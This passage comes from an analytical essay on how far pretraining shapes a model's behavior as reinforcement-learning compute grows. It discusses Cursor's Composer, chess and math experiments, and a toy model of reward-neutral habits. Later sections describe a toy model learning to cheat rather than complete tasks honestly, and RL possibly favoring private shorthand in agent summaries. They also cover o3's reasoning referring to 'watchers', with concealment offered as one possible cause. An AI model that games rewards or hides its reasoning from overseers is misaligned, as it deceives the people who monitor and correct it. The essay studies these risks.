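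The 13-parameter result is therefore better described as selection by a very small update than as strong anchoring. It shows that nearly everything needed for the improvement was already in the frozen weights. But those weights can also produce many other characters and styles, and a 26-byte update might select one of them just as easily. Morris and colleagues tracked accuracy, reward and answer length, none of which would reveal a change in tone or honesty. A direct test would be to train equally small adapters to give a model unusual personalities that it already adopts 10%, 1% and 0.1% of the time. If the rarer ones needed many more parameters, that would suggest that the pretrained prior resists some changes more than others.

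### From word problems to long agent tasks

Results on word problems may be weak evidence about agents that work on a software project or a research question for hours. Morris and colleagues caution that their findings cover only mathematics and may not extend to science or creative writing. Their model could already solve most of GSM8K, so RL mainly had to make it more reliable. Long agent tasks may require behavior that is rare in human text, such as recovering from an error made hundreds of steps earlier.

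Such tasks also give RL less information, because each attempt takes far more tokens and success may be rare at first. Developers can partly make up for this by rewarding intermediate progress. They can also train the model on examples of similar work before RL begins, a stage often called mid-training. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel says that each skill requires demonstrations and grading criteria from at least hundreds of human experts. Much of the behavior of an agent trained this way may come from human examples that belong to neither ordinary pretraining nor RL, and a count of reward bits would not include them.

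During RL, agents can also learn facts that no reward contains. Suppose a coding agent reads in an error message that a library has renamed a function. It uses the new name, and its program passes the tests. RL then makes the whole rollout more likely, including the new name, and after enough such rollouts the model may use that name without looking it up. The reward conveyed at most one bit each time, but the name came from the error message. On a word problem, by contrast, the model itself writes everything after the question.

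The agent still learns at most one bit about the reward per rollout, but that limit no longer applies to what it learns about the world. Over millions of long rollouts, the text an agent reads from files, websites and programs could contain far more information than its rewards. How much of that information ends up in the weights is unknown.

The number of parameters needed may also depend on the breadth of the training. Thirteen were enough for one narrow kind of problem, but a frontier model may go through RL on thousands of kinds of task. Ord expects RL to produce deep but narrow skills, so pretraining would still shape everything that developers don't train directly, though its share would shrink as they train more tasks. Repeating the TinyLoRA experiment on a broad mix of agent tasks would show how quickly the number of parameters needed grows with the variety of the training.

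## Cursor's Composer: more compute after pretraining than during it

R1-Zero's RL took about 3.5% of its training compute, so it can't show what happens when a developer uses as much compute for RL as for pretraining. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, says it has passed that point with its Composer models. Composer is therefore the best public test of the 50% threshold in the scenario *AI 2027*. The naive count of training signals, which gave 99.9%, implies that reaching 50% should change little.

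### How much of the compute was RL?

Cursor first said that it had used more compute after pretraining than during it in February, when it released *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026). It also said that Composer 1.5 started from the same pretrained model as Composer 1 and received 20 times as much RL.

If nearly all of that post-training was RL, and it used only slightly more compute than pretraining, then Composer 1.5's RL compute share would be just over 50%, and Composer 1's about 5%, like DeepSeek-R1's. Cursor would then have two models with the same pretraining on opposite sides of the proposed threshold.

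Composer 2 followed in March with a different starting model, Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor didn't mention Kimi at first. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) reports that after users found out, Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, said only about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model went into the base model. Robinson was answering criticism and had a reason to stress Cursor's own contribution. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Moonshot confirmed that Cursor had added continued pretraining and "high-compute RL" but gave no amounts.

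Composer 2.5 also starts from Kimi K2.5. Cursor says in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that 85% of the model's compute went to "additional training and RL". RL's share of that 85% is unknown, because Cursor says on its forum that the model also went through the company's own continued pretraining and gives no split between the two.

xAI made a similar claim in July 2025. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) describes RL "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, and a chart at the launch put the two stages about level. xAI also said that Grok 4 had ten times the RL compute of Grok 3, according to Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*. If the two models had similar pretraining, RL's share rose from about 9% to 50%.

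| Model | The company's claim | When RL's share would exceed 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Composer 1.5 | Post-training used more compute than pretraining | If nearly all post-training was RL |
| Composer 2 | About 75% of compute was Cursor's own | If RL took over two-thirds of Cursor's part |
| Composer 2.5 | 85% went to additional training and RL | If RL took over 59% of Cursor's part |
| Grok 4 | RL was at pretraining scale | If RL slightly exceeded pretraining |

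### Why the shares are hard to compare

Cursor's announcements don't specify whether its percentages refer to arithmetic operations, GPU hours or money. The choice matters a lot because RL spends much of its time generating text, which uses a GPU less efficiently than pretraining does. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate training costs by assuming that pretraining achieves 15–35% of a GPU's peak speed. For RL, they assume 5–20% in the main text but 1–10% in the appendix.

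If h is RL's share of GPU hours, and u is the fraction of peak speed that each stage achieves, RL's share of operations is

$$s = \frac{h\,u_{\mathrm{RL}}}{h\,u_{\mathrm{RL}} + (1-h)\,u_{\mathrm{pre}}}$$

The next table applies this formula with pretraining at 25% of peak speed.

| RL share of GPU hours | Share of operations, RL at 20% of peak | RL at 5% | RL at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 44% | 17% | 4% |
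| 75% | 71% | 38% | 11% |
| 85% | 82% | 53% | 18% |

Even if RL alone had used 85% of Composer 2.5's GPU hours, it could have performed less than a fifth of the operations. Operations aren't all equivalent either, since Cursor did part of Composer 2's RL calculations with 4-bit numbers but used 8-bit numbers for continued pretraining.

Any RL already done on the starting model would have the opposite effect, making RL's true share of the compute higher than it looks. Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0% on Cursor's benchmark of agent tasks before Cursor trained it, so the tested version had presumably already been post-trained. If Cursor started from that version, the base's part of the compute includes some RL. BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5*, a secondary account, describes a Cursor chart that divides the base's 15% equally between Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5, which wouldn't separate out the RL.

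A starting model can also pick up the results of RL by imitation. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax, another Chinese company, extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude, more than DeepSeek or Moonshot did. If Kimi's training data included answers from an RL-trained model like Claude, Kimi would have learned some behavior through text prediction that originally came from RL. Cursor's compute figures would not include that RL.

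Models with similar RL shares of compute can also differ greatly in how much RL they received. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training took 246 million H100-hours, though this depends on assumptions about how far xAI scaled up from Grok 3. If half of that was RL, Grok 4's RL would have used about 1,200 times the GPU hours of R1-Zero's, while its share of compute would be only 14 times as high.

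### Two stages of training

Cursor has published much more about how it trained Composer 2 than about how it divided the compute. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two stages. In the first, Cursor continued pretraining Kimi K2.5 on mostly code, then briefly used supervised fine-tuning on coding tasks. In the second, it used RL to train the model on software tasks in simulated Cursor sessions, where the model could edit files, run commands and search the web. Cursor sampled several rollouts for each task, never used a task twice and updated all the weights.

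Continued pretraining may strengthen anchoring, because it trains the model to predict existing code, much of it presumably written by people, while RL may weaken it by training the model to earn reward. A figure that combines the two, such as Cursor's 85%, is therefore a poor guide to how far training has weakened the influence of human text.

Cursor also ran a small version of the counterfactual test. It gave copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model three different amounts of continued pretraining, followed by a little supervised fine-tuning and then identical RL. The copies that predicted code better before RL earned more reward after a fixed number of RL steps. The starting model therefore still affected the outcome, at least in coding skill, though a longer run might have narrowed the gap.

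Composer 2's RL included a KL penalty, and Cursor's way of estimating the divergence is a small clue about its size. For a sample x from distribution q, let r be p(x)/q(x). Two common estimates of the divergence from q to p are

$$k_1 = -\log r, \qquad k_3 = (r - 1) - \log r$$

k₁ and k₃ are both correct on average. Many trainers use k₃ because it is less noisy when the distributions are close, but it is much noisier than k₁ when they are far apart. For two bell curves of equal width that are 0.005 nats apart, the standard deviation is 0.007 for k₃ and 0.1 for k₁. At 4.5 nats, it is about 90 for k₃ and 3 for k₁.

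Cursor chose k₁ because of this problem at large divergences, so it may have expected the model to move quite far. The main text of the report doesn't say how large the measured divergence was, how heavily the penalty was weighted or which model was the reference. If Cursor kept replacing the reference with recent versions of Composer, as DeepSeek did with its own model, the penalty would not have kept Composer close to Kimi.

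### More reliable and broader?

Both average and best-of-K performance rose during Composer 2's RL. Best-of-K is the best result among K attempts, which makes it the equivalent of pass@k for graded rewards. Cursor's researchers contrast this with findings that RL makes models more reliable without widening the range of problems they can solve. They conclude that their RL improved the model's coverage of correct solutions instead of only reweighting a fixed set.

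This is evidence against a simple version of the novelty claim, in which heavy RL can only concentrate a model on what it already does often. It contradicts Yue and colleagues less directly than it might seem, because their base models overtook the RL-trained ones mainly when each model got many attempts per task. Suppose RL raises the success rate per attempt from 10% to 60% on 90 tasks but lowers it from 2% to zero on 10 others. Best-of-8, the share of tasks solved at least once in eight attempts, would rise from 53% to 90%, while best-of-256 would fall from nearly 100% to 90%. To rule out such a loss, Cursor would have to sample the starting model hundreds of times on each task.

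If the gain in coverage is real, the share of compute spent after pretraining is only one possible explanation. Cursor never repeated a task and kept adding harder ones, so the model had less chance to settle into a few familiar solutions. Yue and colleagues' runs were also much shorter and covered a narrower range of problems.

Composer learned, among other things, how to work with Cursor's own tools. It scored 61.3% on CursorBench, which Cursor builds from its engineers' coding sessions, compared with 36.0% for Kimi K2.5. On the public benchmark SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer scored 73.7%, while Kimi scored 65.1% with Cursor's tools and 73.0% in Moonshot's own test. The improvement was therefore 8.6 or 0.7 points, depending on which Kimi score is the baseline.

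### Reasoning in code comments

Cursor's researchers saw two unwanted habits appear during RL. The model began to leave long chains of reasoning in code comments, and at times it stopped using any tool except the terminal. Cursor responded by adding rewards to discourage such behavior, in addition to its existing rewards for coding style, communication and finishing to-do items.

The reasoning in comments may have been a side effect of another reward. Cursor penalized long rollouts by

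$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q} - 1}{k(1-q)}$$

where x is a weighted total of the model's thinking, tool use and messages, and k and q set the curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, an extra unit of effort costs 1 at the start of a task but only 0.1 when x has reached 99. This lets the model think longer about hard problems. If a token of thinking counted for more in x than a token of edited code, moving the reasoning into comments would reduce the penalty. Cursor doesn't give the weights, so this is a guess.

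Neither habit is good evidence that pretraining had stopped anchoring the model. People write comments, and some programmers do nearly everything in a terminal, so RL may have exaggerated behavior that was already there. But a person would rarely leave pages of deliberation in finished code, and that habit needed an explicit correction. The report's main text doesn't give the training steps at which the habits appeared, so we can't tell what share of compute RL had reached when they began.

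The corrections also make Composer's final style hard to interpret. If it writes clear messages and tidy code, it could have inherited that from human text or learned it from Cursor's rewards. The same problem arises with R1, whose conversational tone DeepSeek deliberately added.

Cursor left out GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation because the division magnifies small behavioral differences among equally correct rollouts. This choice probably affected style more than the compute share did. Suppose all 16 rollouts on a task pass, but half score 1.00 and half score 0.99 because they are slightly longer. After the division, their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if half had passed and half had failed. With the division, more RL on tasks the model had already mastered would have changed its style considerably for almost no gain in reward.

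For Composer 2.5, Cursor added a method that makes compute and reward even less complete measures of training. When the model makes a mistake, such as calling a tool that doesn't exist, the trainers insert a short hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools. The model's probabilities with the hint become the target, and a KL loss pulls its probabilities without the hint toward them. Unlike the usual KL penalty, this loss moves the model toward behavior the trainers want. The hint can provide far more information than the single bit in a pass or fail, but the method works only because the model can already follow hints.

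### What happened when RL passed 50%?

Comparing Composer 1 with Composer 1.5 is the closest thing to a direct test of the threshold. Cursor says that coding ability kept improving as it scaled up RL, with the largest gains on hard tasks. In the Composer 2 report, Composer 1.5 scores 6.2 points higher than Composer 1 on CursorBench, 7.9 higher on the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench and 9.0 higher on SWE-bench Multilingual. Cursor calls the improvement predictable and reports no sudden change.

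Nothing in the training procedure suggests that behavior should change suddenly when RL reaches a particular share of total compute. In a run that ends with RL at 50%, the share is already 33% halfway through RL, and the model is updated in the same way before and after any such threshold. Cursor reports little besides coding scores for these two models, and those scores could rise smoothly while some other behavior changed sharply. A proper comparison would also measure reward-neutral behavior in both models.

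Even then, the amount of RL wouldn't be the only difference. Composer 1.5 generates reasoning before it acts, and it learned during RL to summarize its work when it runs out of room in its context window. The researchers found with Composer 2 that such summaries led to fewer errors and used far fewer tokens than summaries from a separate prompt.

Those summaries are a good place to look for language drift. Composer both writes and reads them, and the final reward applies to every token in the chain, so RL could favor a private shorthand, as it did with Facebook's negotiators. Researchers could test for this by checking whether Kimi K2.5 and human programmers can continue the work as well from Composer's summaries as from ordinary notes of the same length. The main text of the Composer 2 report describes no such test.

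### OpenAI's figures for pretraining

Later disclosures don't include the missing comparison. Cursor says that Grok 4.7, which it trained jointly with SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), had a larger base model and a longer RL run than Grok 4.6. Both stages may have used more compute, so RL's share could have gone up or down.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki reports the log-perplexity of the company's models on its internal code. These figures describe only pretraining. Log-perplexity is the pretraining loss, −log p, averaged per token. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that produced groundbreaking results in mathematics. With natural logarithms, those values correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

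Pachocki describes pretraining as the source of a model's capabilities and RL as one of several ways to elicit them. But OpenAI's graph shows little difference in log-perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. The newsletter thezvi infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, but notes that a change of tokenizer may have distorted the graph. The two views are compatible if GPT-4's pretraining had already produced abilities that only later training made usable. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity doesn't measure the gains from step-by-step reasoning.

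These figures don't include the share of compute used for RL, but the same measurement could help test for anchoring. Developers could compare a model's log-perplexity on ordinary human text before and after RL, as Facebook's researchers did with their negotiating agent. A large rise would show that the model had become worse at predicting human writing. A small rise would be less informative, because a model might still predict human text well when asked to continue it but behave quite differently as an agent.

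Comparable base models would also help. Microsoft reports that its MAI-2 Base has a log-perplexity of 0.819 on OpenAI's test text, which it describes as in the same range as GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. If two such models went through very different amounts of RL, differences in their reward-neutral behavior would be better evidence of how compute share affects behavior than coding scores are, although their pretraining data could still explain some of the differences.

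## Small models with both training stages controlled

Academic researchers can rerun a small model's training with half the pretraining or twice the RL because they train it from scratch and control both stages. These models usually have a billion parameters or fewer. Nobody outside Cursor can run that kind of experiment on Composer.

### How early RL can begin

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens of text, a fifth of it mathematics, and saved copies along the way. They trained some copies with RL on mathematics problems, using a right-or-wrong reward. They fine-tuned others on worked solutions, either alone or followed by RL. Each run continued until the model stopped improving.

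RL worked surprisingly early in pretraining. After 4 billion tokens, the model solved about 2% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K on the first attempt, and RL raised that to about 18%. By a common rule of thumb, a model this size needs 20 billion tokens for adequate pretraining. From 10 billion tokens on, RL alone did about as well as fine-tuning followed by RL, although RL alone used no worked solutions.

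The 18% figure is a best case because the researchers ran RL from the early copies with four random seeds and reported the best one, according to *RL Excursions during Pretraining* (2026), the project's earlier web version. For copies taken between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some seeds barely improved on the test even though their training rewards were similar to those of the successful seeds. The researchers suspect that the models in the failed runs memorized answers or learned superficial patterns.

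On competition problems, RL alone improved the model's scores, but not to the level reached by fine-tuning on worked solutions. To close the gap, Bansal and colleagues tried a model with 4 billion parameters, which scored higher both before and after RL but gained no more from RL than the smaller model did. They also added 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to the smaller model's pretraining, which made its gain from RL much larger.

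### Does RL widen or narrow the range of solutions?

When RL started directly from a pretrained copy, both pass@1 and pass@32 rose. When RL followed fine-tuning, pass@1 still rose but pass@32 fell, much as Yue and colleagues had found at larger k. Bansal and colleagues conclude that RL by itself expands what a model can do and that the narrowing comes from the fine-tuning. They suggest in the web version that fine-tuning had already shown the model solutions to the same questions, so RL mostly concentrated on those solutions.

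That conclusion is too general, because Yue and colleagues' 450-step run also started directly from a base model, yet its pass@256 fell. The difference may come from k, since 32 attempts can miss solutions that a model produces only rarely. If RL raises a solution's frequency from one attempt in 500 to one in 20, pass@32 goes from 6% to 81%, even though the starting model could already produce it. Answer format may also have contributed, since the pretrained copies had to pick it up from eight examples in the prompt, while the RL-trained models had learned it during training.

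### Chess from human games to puzzles

Chess makes it easier to see what RL changes because researchers can calculate a model's probability for every legal move and check which move is best. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) built a chess version of the usual language-model pipeline, with models from 5 million to 1 billion parameters.

The researchers wrote each move as four tokens from a vocabulary of 81 and pretrained the models to predict moves in games that people had played on the website Lichess. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train the models on examples of reasoning. For each example, a pretrained model with 200 million parameters proposed several continuations of a position, and the researchers wrote them out one after another, followed by the best one as the answer. The models' reasoning therefore consists entirely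 of chess moves. Finally, the researchers trained the models with RL on puzzles with a single correct line of play, giving a reward of 1 for playing every move correctly and 0 otherwise.

The main experiment combined four model sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, with different amounts of pretraining, for 36 RL runs in all. Most runs lasted between 1,000 and 5,000 steps. Shen and colleagues found that one formula fit them well:

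$$R = f(L) + g(N, T)\,\big(\log_{10} C - 20\big)$$

R is the share of puzzles solved on the first attempt, and C is the RL compute in arithmetic operations. L is the pretraining loss on human games, N is the number of parameters, and T is the number of pretraining tokens. f is the predicted score after 10²⁰ operations of RL, and g is the points gained each time RL compute grows tenfold.

Both parts depend on pretraining. With the published coefficients, lowering the pretraining loss from 0.55 to 0.50 raises f from 14% to 24% on puzzles of intermediate difficulty. Increasing the pretraining tokens tenfold adds about 1.7 percentage points to g. Larger models also improve slightly faster.

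In this form of the counterfactual test, more RL did not reduce the effect of the starting model. The rank correlation between pretraining loss and puzzle score strengthened from 0.93 to 0.99 as RL compute rose from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ operations. Since g grows with pretraining, the formula also predicts that well-pretrained models pull further ahead as RL continues. Only the 20-million-parameter models trained long enough for the researchers to estimate where their scores would level off. The estimated ceilings ranged from 12% to 47% and were generally higher for models with more pretraining.

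AlphaZero became far stronger than these models without any human games, but it had a search procedure that improved on the moves it would otherwise have chosen. Shen and colleagues' models had only the puzzle results to learn from. The experiment also measures only skill. Each puzzle has one correct move, so the scores can't show whether a model still favored human-like moves when several moves were equally good.

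### How to divide the compute

Pretraining and RL share a fixed compute budget, so the formula also implies a best way to divide it. At small budgets, nearly all the compute should go to pretraining, because RL can do little with a weak starting model, but RL's share should increase as the budget grows. In the measured runs of the 20-million-parameter model, the best RL share rose from 5% to 32%. The fitted formula gives a best share of about 20% at the budget where a 50-million-parameter model becomes the best choice, rising to about 28% for a 680-million-parameter model.

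Those shares count operations. If pretraining ran at 25% of peak GPU speed and RL at 5%, two of the speeds assumed earlier for Composer, RL with 28% of the operations would take about two-thirds of the GPU hours. Composer's reported figures might therefore not be far from this recommendation, depending on how Cursor counted compute.

The recommendation also applies only to pass@1. RL barely changed pass@16 in the larger models and sometimes lowered it, so more pretraining was often the better way to raise it. Even for pass@1, a range of RL shares gives almost the same score. The best share is the point where more RL stops being worth the compute, which could be well before or after human habits disappear.

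### Limits of the formula

Shen and colleagues caution against using the formula far outside the range they measured, because it is a straight-line approximation to part of a curve that must eventually level off. On the easiest puzzles, the stronger models had nearly leveled off and gained little from further RL, which would let weaker models catch up.

The formula predicts larger models' scores less accurately. When the researchers left one of the four sizes out of the fit and predicted its scores, the typical error was 1.3 to 1.7 percentage points for the three smaller sizes and 4.8 for the largest. They expect errors at least that large beyond 680 million parameters. Their calculations cover training runs of up to 10²¹ operations, which a single modern GPU could perform in roughly a month. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took hundreds of thousands of times as many.

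Chess also lacks much of what makes language difficult, since its models need no knowledge of the world and a puzzle's answer is either right or wrong. Shen and colleagues say their numbers are not predictions for language models, but they found the same general pattern in a language model with about a billion parameters, pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. The copies with more pretraining did better after RL and improved faster during it. That test used one model size and one pretraining run, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

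### Rare moves and favorite mistakes

To see how RL changed individual decisions, Shen and colleagues compared a 50-million-parameter model's move probabilities on unseen test puzzles before RL and after up to 750 steps of it.

On easy puzzles, RL mostly amplified correct moves already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three. But it also more often strengthened a wrong move the model already favored, while the correct one stayed out of the top three. These opposite effects help explain why pass@1 rose but pass@16 did not rise consistently.

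On one hard puzzle, the pretrained model gave about 95% of its probability to a wrong move and almost none to the right one. Fine-tuning spread the probability over many moves, but the right move's probability was still low. During RL, the right move gradually became the most likely, though another wrong move kept a substantial share.

Ordinary sampling can find a move with a probability just under 5%, which appears at least once in about a third of groups of eight rollouts, the size used here. The results therefore don't show that RL finds moves the starting model would never have made, but they do show that RL does more than make the model more confident in its existing preferences. Shen and colleagues tested this by raising every move's probability to the same power and rescaling, which exaggerates existing preferences. Even the best-fitting power accounted for only about 17% of the difference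 between the fine-tuned model and the RL-trained one.

### One format replaces the others

Pretraining text usually contains many ways of doing the same task, and RL may keep only one of them. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Echo Chamber* by pretraining models from scratch on mathematical documents mixed with up to three sets of solved problems. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 solve problems with code, each in its own recognizable style, and OpenMathInstruct2 solves them in ordinary English. They then trained the models by RL on GSM8K with a right-or-wrong reward and tracked the format of the models' answers.

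The models quickly settled on one format, often during their first pass through the problems, and accuracy rose most at the same time.

| Model and solved problems in pretraining | Before RL | Favored after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million parameters, TinyGSM and four passes through OpenMathInstruct1 | 28% TinyGSM, 62% OpenMathInstruct1 | TinyGSM |
| 150 million parameters, TinyGSM and eight passes through OpenMathInstruct1 | Similar proportions | OpenMathInstruct1 |
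| 150 million parameters, all three sets | Mixed | TinyGSM |
| 1 billion parameters, all three sets | Mixed, with English least common | English |

Neither starting frequency nor starting accuracy reliably predicted which format would dominate after RL. In the first row, the less common format did. In the second, TinyGSM answers were more accurate before RL, but the model switched to the other format and its overall accuracy fell. The larger model switched to English even though English was its least common format and TinyGSM its most accurate one. Zhao and colleagues think the larger model could solve problems in English better, while the smaller one depended on simple code. A format's potential for improvement may therefore matter more than its starting accuracy.

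These models stayed anchored to pretraining in that every winning format came from it, but RL didn't preserve the proportions in which they used the formats. Other language models wrote all three sets of solutions, so the experiment tests anchoring to pretraining data rather than to human writing.

A stronger KL penalty preserved some variety in the answers. With a coefficient of 0.001, the smaller model trained on all three sets ended up using only TinyGSM's format. When the coefficient was 0.01, the model kept some English answers and reached about the same pass@1, and its pass@64 no longer declined.

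Format affects reward in these experiments, because some formats gave more correct answers than others. The choice between single and double quotation marks is closer to neutral, since it doesn't change what the program computes. Zhao and colleagues also pretrained a model on TinyGSM alone. Solutions in that dataset put a description of the problem in quotation marks at the top of the code. Before RL, the model sometimes used single marks and sometimes double ones, but during RL it settled on one kind.

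### Two behaviors with equal rewards

A very simple model shows how a choice that doesn't affect reward can become one-sided. A LessWrong post by Geodesic Research, a group that studies how a model's dispositions before RL affect what it learns, analyzes a policy with three possible actions. Actions A and B earn the same reward, and the third earns less. A might be completing a coding task in a cheerful tone, and B completing it in an anxious tone.

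If success earns 1 and failure 0, the success rate is J = p_A + p_B. The average policy gradient raises A's logit (its score before the network converts scores into probabilities) at the rate p_A(1 − J), and B's at the rate p_B(1 − J). Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\frac{d}{dt} \ln \frac{p_A}{p_B} = (p_A - p_B)(1 - J)$$

Here t is the amount of RL, measured as the number of steps times the learning rate. The right side is positive whenever A is more common than B and the model still sometimes fails, so A's lead keeps growing even though A is no better than B.

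In an earlier example, formal answers started out four times as common as casual ones, but a much smaller lead also grows. Suppose the model initially succeeds with A in 6% of attempts, succeeds with B in 4% and fails in 90%. The table gives the amount of RL as a multiple of the amount needed to reach 50% success.

| Success rate | Amount of RL | A's share of successes | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
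| 10% | 0 | 60% | 4% |
| 50% | 1 | 69% | 15% |
| 90% | 2 | 82% | 17% |
| 99% | 8 | 92% | 8% |
| 99.9% | 62 | 97% | 3% |

B first becomes four times as common, because RL replaces failures with both kinds of success. Later it declines, although it still earns full reward every time. Someone who measured B only at the start and at 90% success would wrongly conclude that RL favored it.

More RL therefore makes the most common reward-neutral habit more dominant and gradually removes the alternatives. If that habit comes from human text, heavy RL could make a model follow it more consistently while losing the variety found among people. The change slows as the model fails less often, so more training on tasks it has mastered should do little to its habits, while a steady supply of harder tasks would keep changing them.

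Chance can have the same effect as an initial lead. Geodesic Research simulated runs that started with A and B equally common and estimated the gradient from a limited number of samples, as real training does. Whichever action came up more often early on tended to become even more common, so identical starting points led to different results. The results varied more with small batches and high learning rates. A strong habit after RL may therefore come from a few early batches rather than from pretraining. Telling these two causes apart would take several runs from the same starting model.

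A model might complete a task either to help the user or to earn reward. If both motives work equally well in training, the reward is the same for either one. In Geodesic Research's simulations, runs that began with different mixtures of motives looked identical during training but behaved differently in new situations.

### Adding a KL or entropy term

Geodesic Research's model has no KL penalty, and adding one changes where training ends. Korbak and colleagues' result implies that, with a KL penalty for moving away from a fixed starting model, the best policy keeps A and B in their original 60:40 proportion, however small the penalty's coefficient β is.

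A real run may never reach that point. In the numerical example, with β at 0.1, A's share of successes rises to about 77% as the success rate reaches 90%, then falls back toward 60%. With β at 0.001, the coefficient DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, the share doesn't start to fall until the success rate has passed 99.99%, when A makes up more than 99% of successes. A weak penalty can therefore let a model almost completely lose a reward-neutral habit in any run of realistic length.

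With an entropy bonus, which rewards variety, the best policy instead takes all equally rewarded actions equally often, so A and B end at 50:50 wherever they started. This protects variety but not the pretrained prior. If a third action, C, also earned full reward but the starting model took it only once in a million attempts, the entropy bonus would eventually give it a third of the successes, while the KL penalty would keep it extremely rare. In language, where many strange wordings can lead to a correct answer, a strong entropy bonus could move a model away from human habits.

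### When the rewards differ slightly

Few behaviors have no effect at all on reward, and in this model even a small difference in reward eventually outweighs the starting point. In Geodesic Research's example, an honest way of completing tasks works 80% of the time and a cheat always works. A model that starts out rarely cheating learns the honest method first, but with enough RL it switches to cheating.

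How long the switch takes depends on how rare cheating is. Suppose the model has already learned the honest method and cheats with a small probability h. Writing δ for the difference in average reward, the policy gradient gives

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = 2\delta\, h^2 (1-h)^2$$

Cheating takes over after an amount of RL roughly proportional to 1/(δh). With δ at 0.2 and h at 1%, cheating reaches half of all attempts after about 31 times as much RL as the first example needed to reach 50% success. With h at 0.1%, it takes about 290 times as much. Making the reward difference ten times smaller also delays the switch about tenfold. In this model, the amount of RL needed before the starting point stops governing a behavior depends on how rare the better-rewarded alternative is and how much more it earns.

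Real language models may not follow these equations closely. The toy model has a separate logit for each action and only one task, whereas a network's shared weights let training on one task change behavior on another. Geodesic Research says its results are not proof that the same effects occur in language models. It proposes fine-tuning models to show an irrelevant trait, such as calling software bugs goblins, at different rates, then measuring how common the trait is after RL.

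## Frontier reasoning models: reasoning text, reward-seeking and character

As in Geodesic Research's simulations, a large reasoning model's scores don't show why it behaves as it does or whether human text still shapes its behavior. Some observers have therefore looked for outward signs that reward now determines its behavior, and they point to reasoning text that no longer reads like ordinary language, effort aimed at the grader instead of the task, and changes in the model's apparent character. All of these can also occur while pretraining still anchors the model.

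### Odd words in the reasoning

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception, published strange examples of this reasoning from OpenAI's models. *Towards a typology of strange LLM chains of thought*, an essay on LessWrong, reprints several. In one, the model o3 writes "watchers" to mean people who might be reading its reasoning. Another passage is ungrammatical ("vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade"). In another, a model repeats words such as "vantage" and "disclaim" ten or more times, writes that it is going insane, and then returns to the question in fairly plain English.

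The essay suggests six possible causes of the odd text, which may overlap. The text might be a more efficient language, or a kind of break that helps the model when it is stuck. It might also be a useless habit, random drift, a conflict between two learned habits or an attempt at concealment. One LessWrong commenter adds that o3's reasoning looked less degenerate before safety training, which acted directly on the reasoning text. If so, heavy RL may not be the main cause of the repetition.

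The essay attributes useless habits to RL reinforcing everything in a successful rollout, including words that contributed nothing. On average, though, this effect cancels out. Suppose a model adds a meaningless word 1% of the time after some good reasoning, and succeeds with an advantage of 1 whether or not it adds the word. A rollout with the word raises the word's logit by 0.99, and a rollout without it lowers the logit by 0.01. Rollouts without the word are 99 times as common, so the average change is zero. The word can still spread by chance, since a batch of 100 such rollouts contains it at least twice about a quarter of the time. It could also spread through shared weights if it resembles something the reward favors.

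For *Exploring reinforcement learning effects on chain of thought*, a project from the research program SPAR, researchers used GRPO to train models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. Several runs with different random seeds produced the same out-of-place tokens, including "Schedulers" and "Illuminate". If chance alone determined the odd words, they should have differed between runs. The starting model probably made these tokens more likely than other nonsense, in which case even the gibberish depended on the prior.

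The project got this result by raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common. A temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results. Suppose one token is the obvious continuation and 100,000 unsuitable tokens are each a hundred-millionth as likely. Together, the unsuitable tokens come up 0.1% of the time at a temperature of 1, about 7% of the time at 1.3 and 32% of the time at 1.5. In the project's runs on grade-school problems, odd tokens accumulated at 1.5 when the researchers also added an entropy bonus, but there were few or none at 1.3. Accuracy held steady or rose, and the model seemed to solve the problems entirely through the readable reasoning between the odd tokens.

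### Pressure on length

A common suggestion is that models invent a compressed language because training penalizes long answers. The SPAR researchers tested this with the reward

$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] - \alpha\,|n - n^*|$$

where n is the length of the response in tokens, n* is the length the prompt asks for, and α is usually 0.002. They hoped to produce reasoning that people couldn't read but that still worked, and they found no good examples of it. When they asked for 50 tokens on every one of about 30,000 problems, the model mostly stopped doing useful reasoning and adjusted its answers to hit 50 tokens exactly. In a gentler version, with targets that shrank gradually, responses averaged about 180 tokens. Accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%, but the text was generally still legible.

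The reward partly explains this. If reasoning succeeds 80% of the time and a 50-token guess succeeds 10% of the time, guessing earns more reward per token whenever reasoning takes over 400 tokens. The model would need to discover a compressed language for its reasoning before guessing became the better choice.

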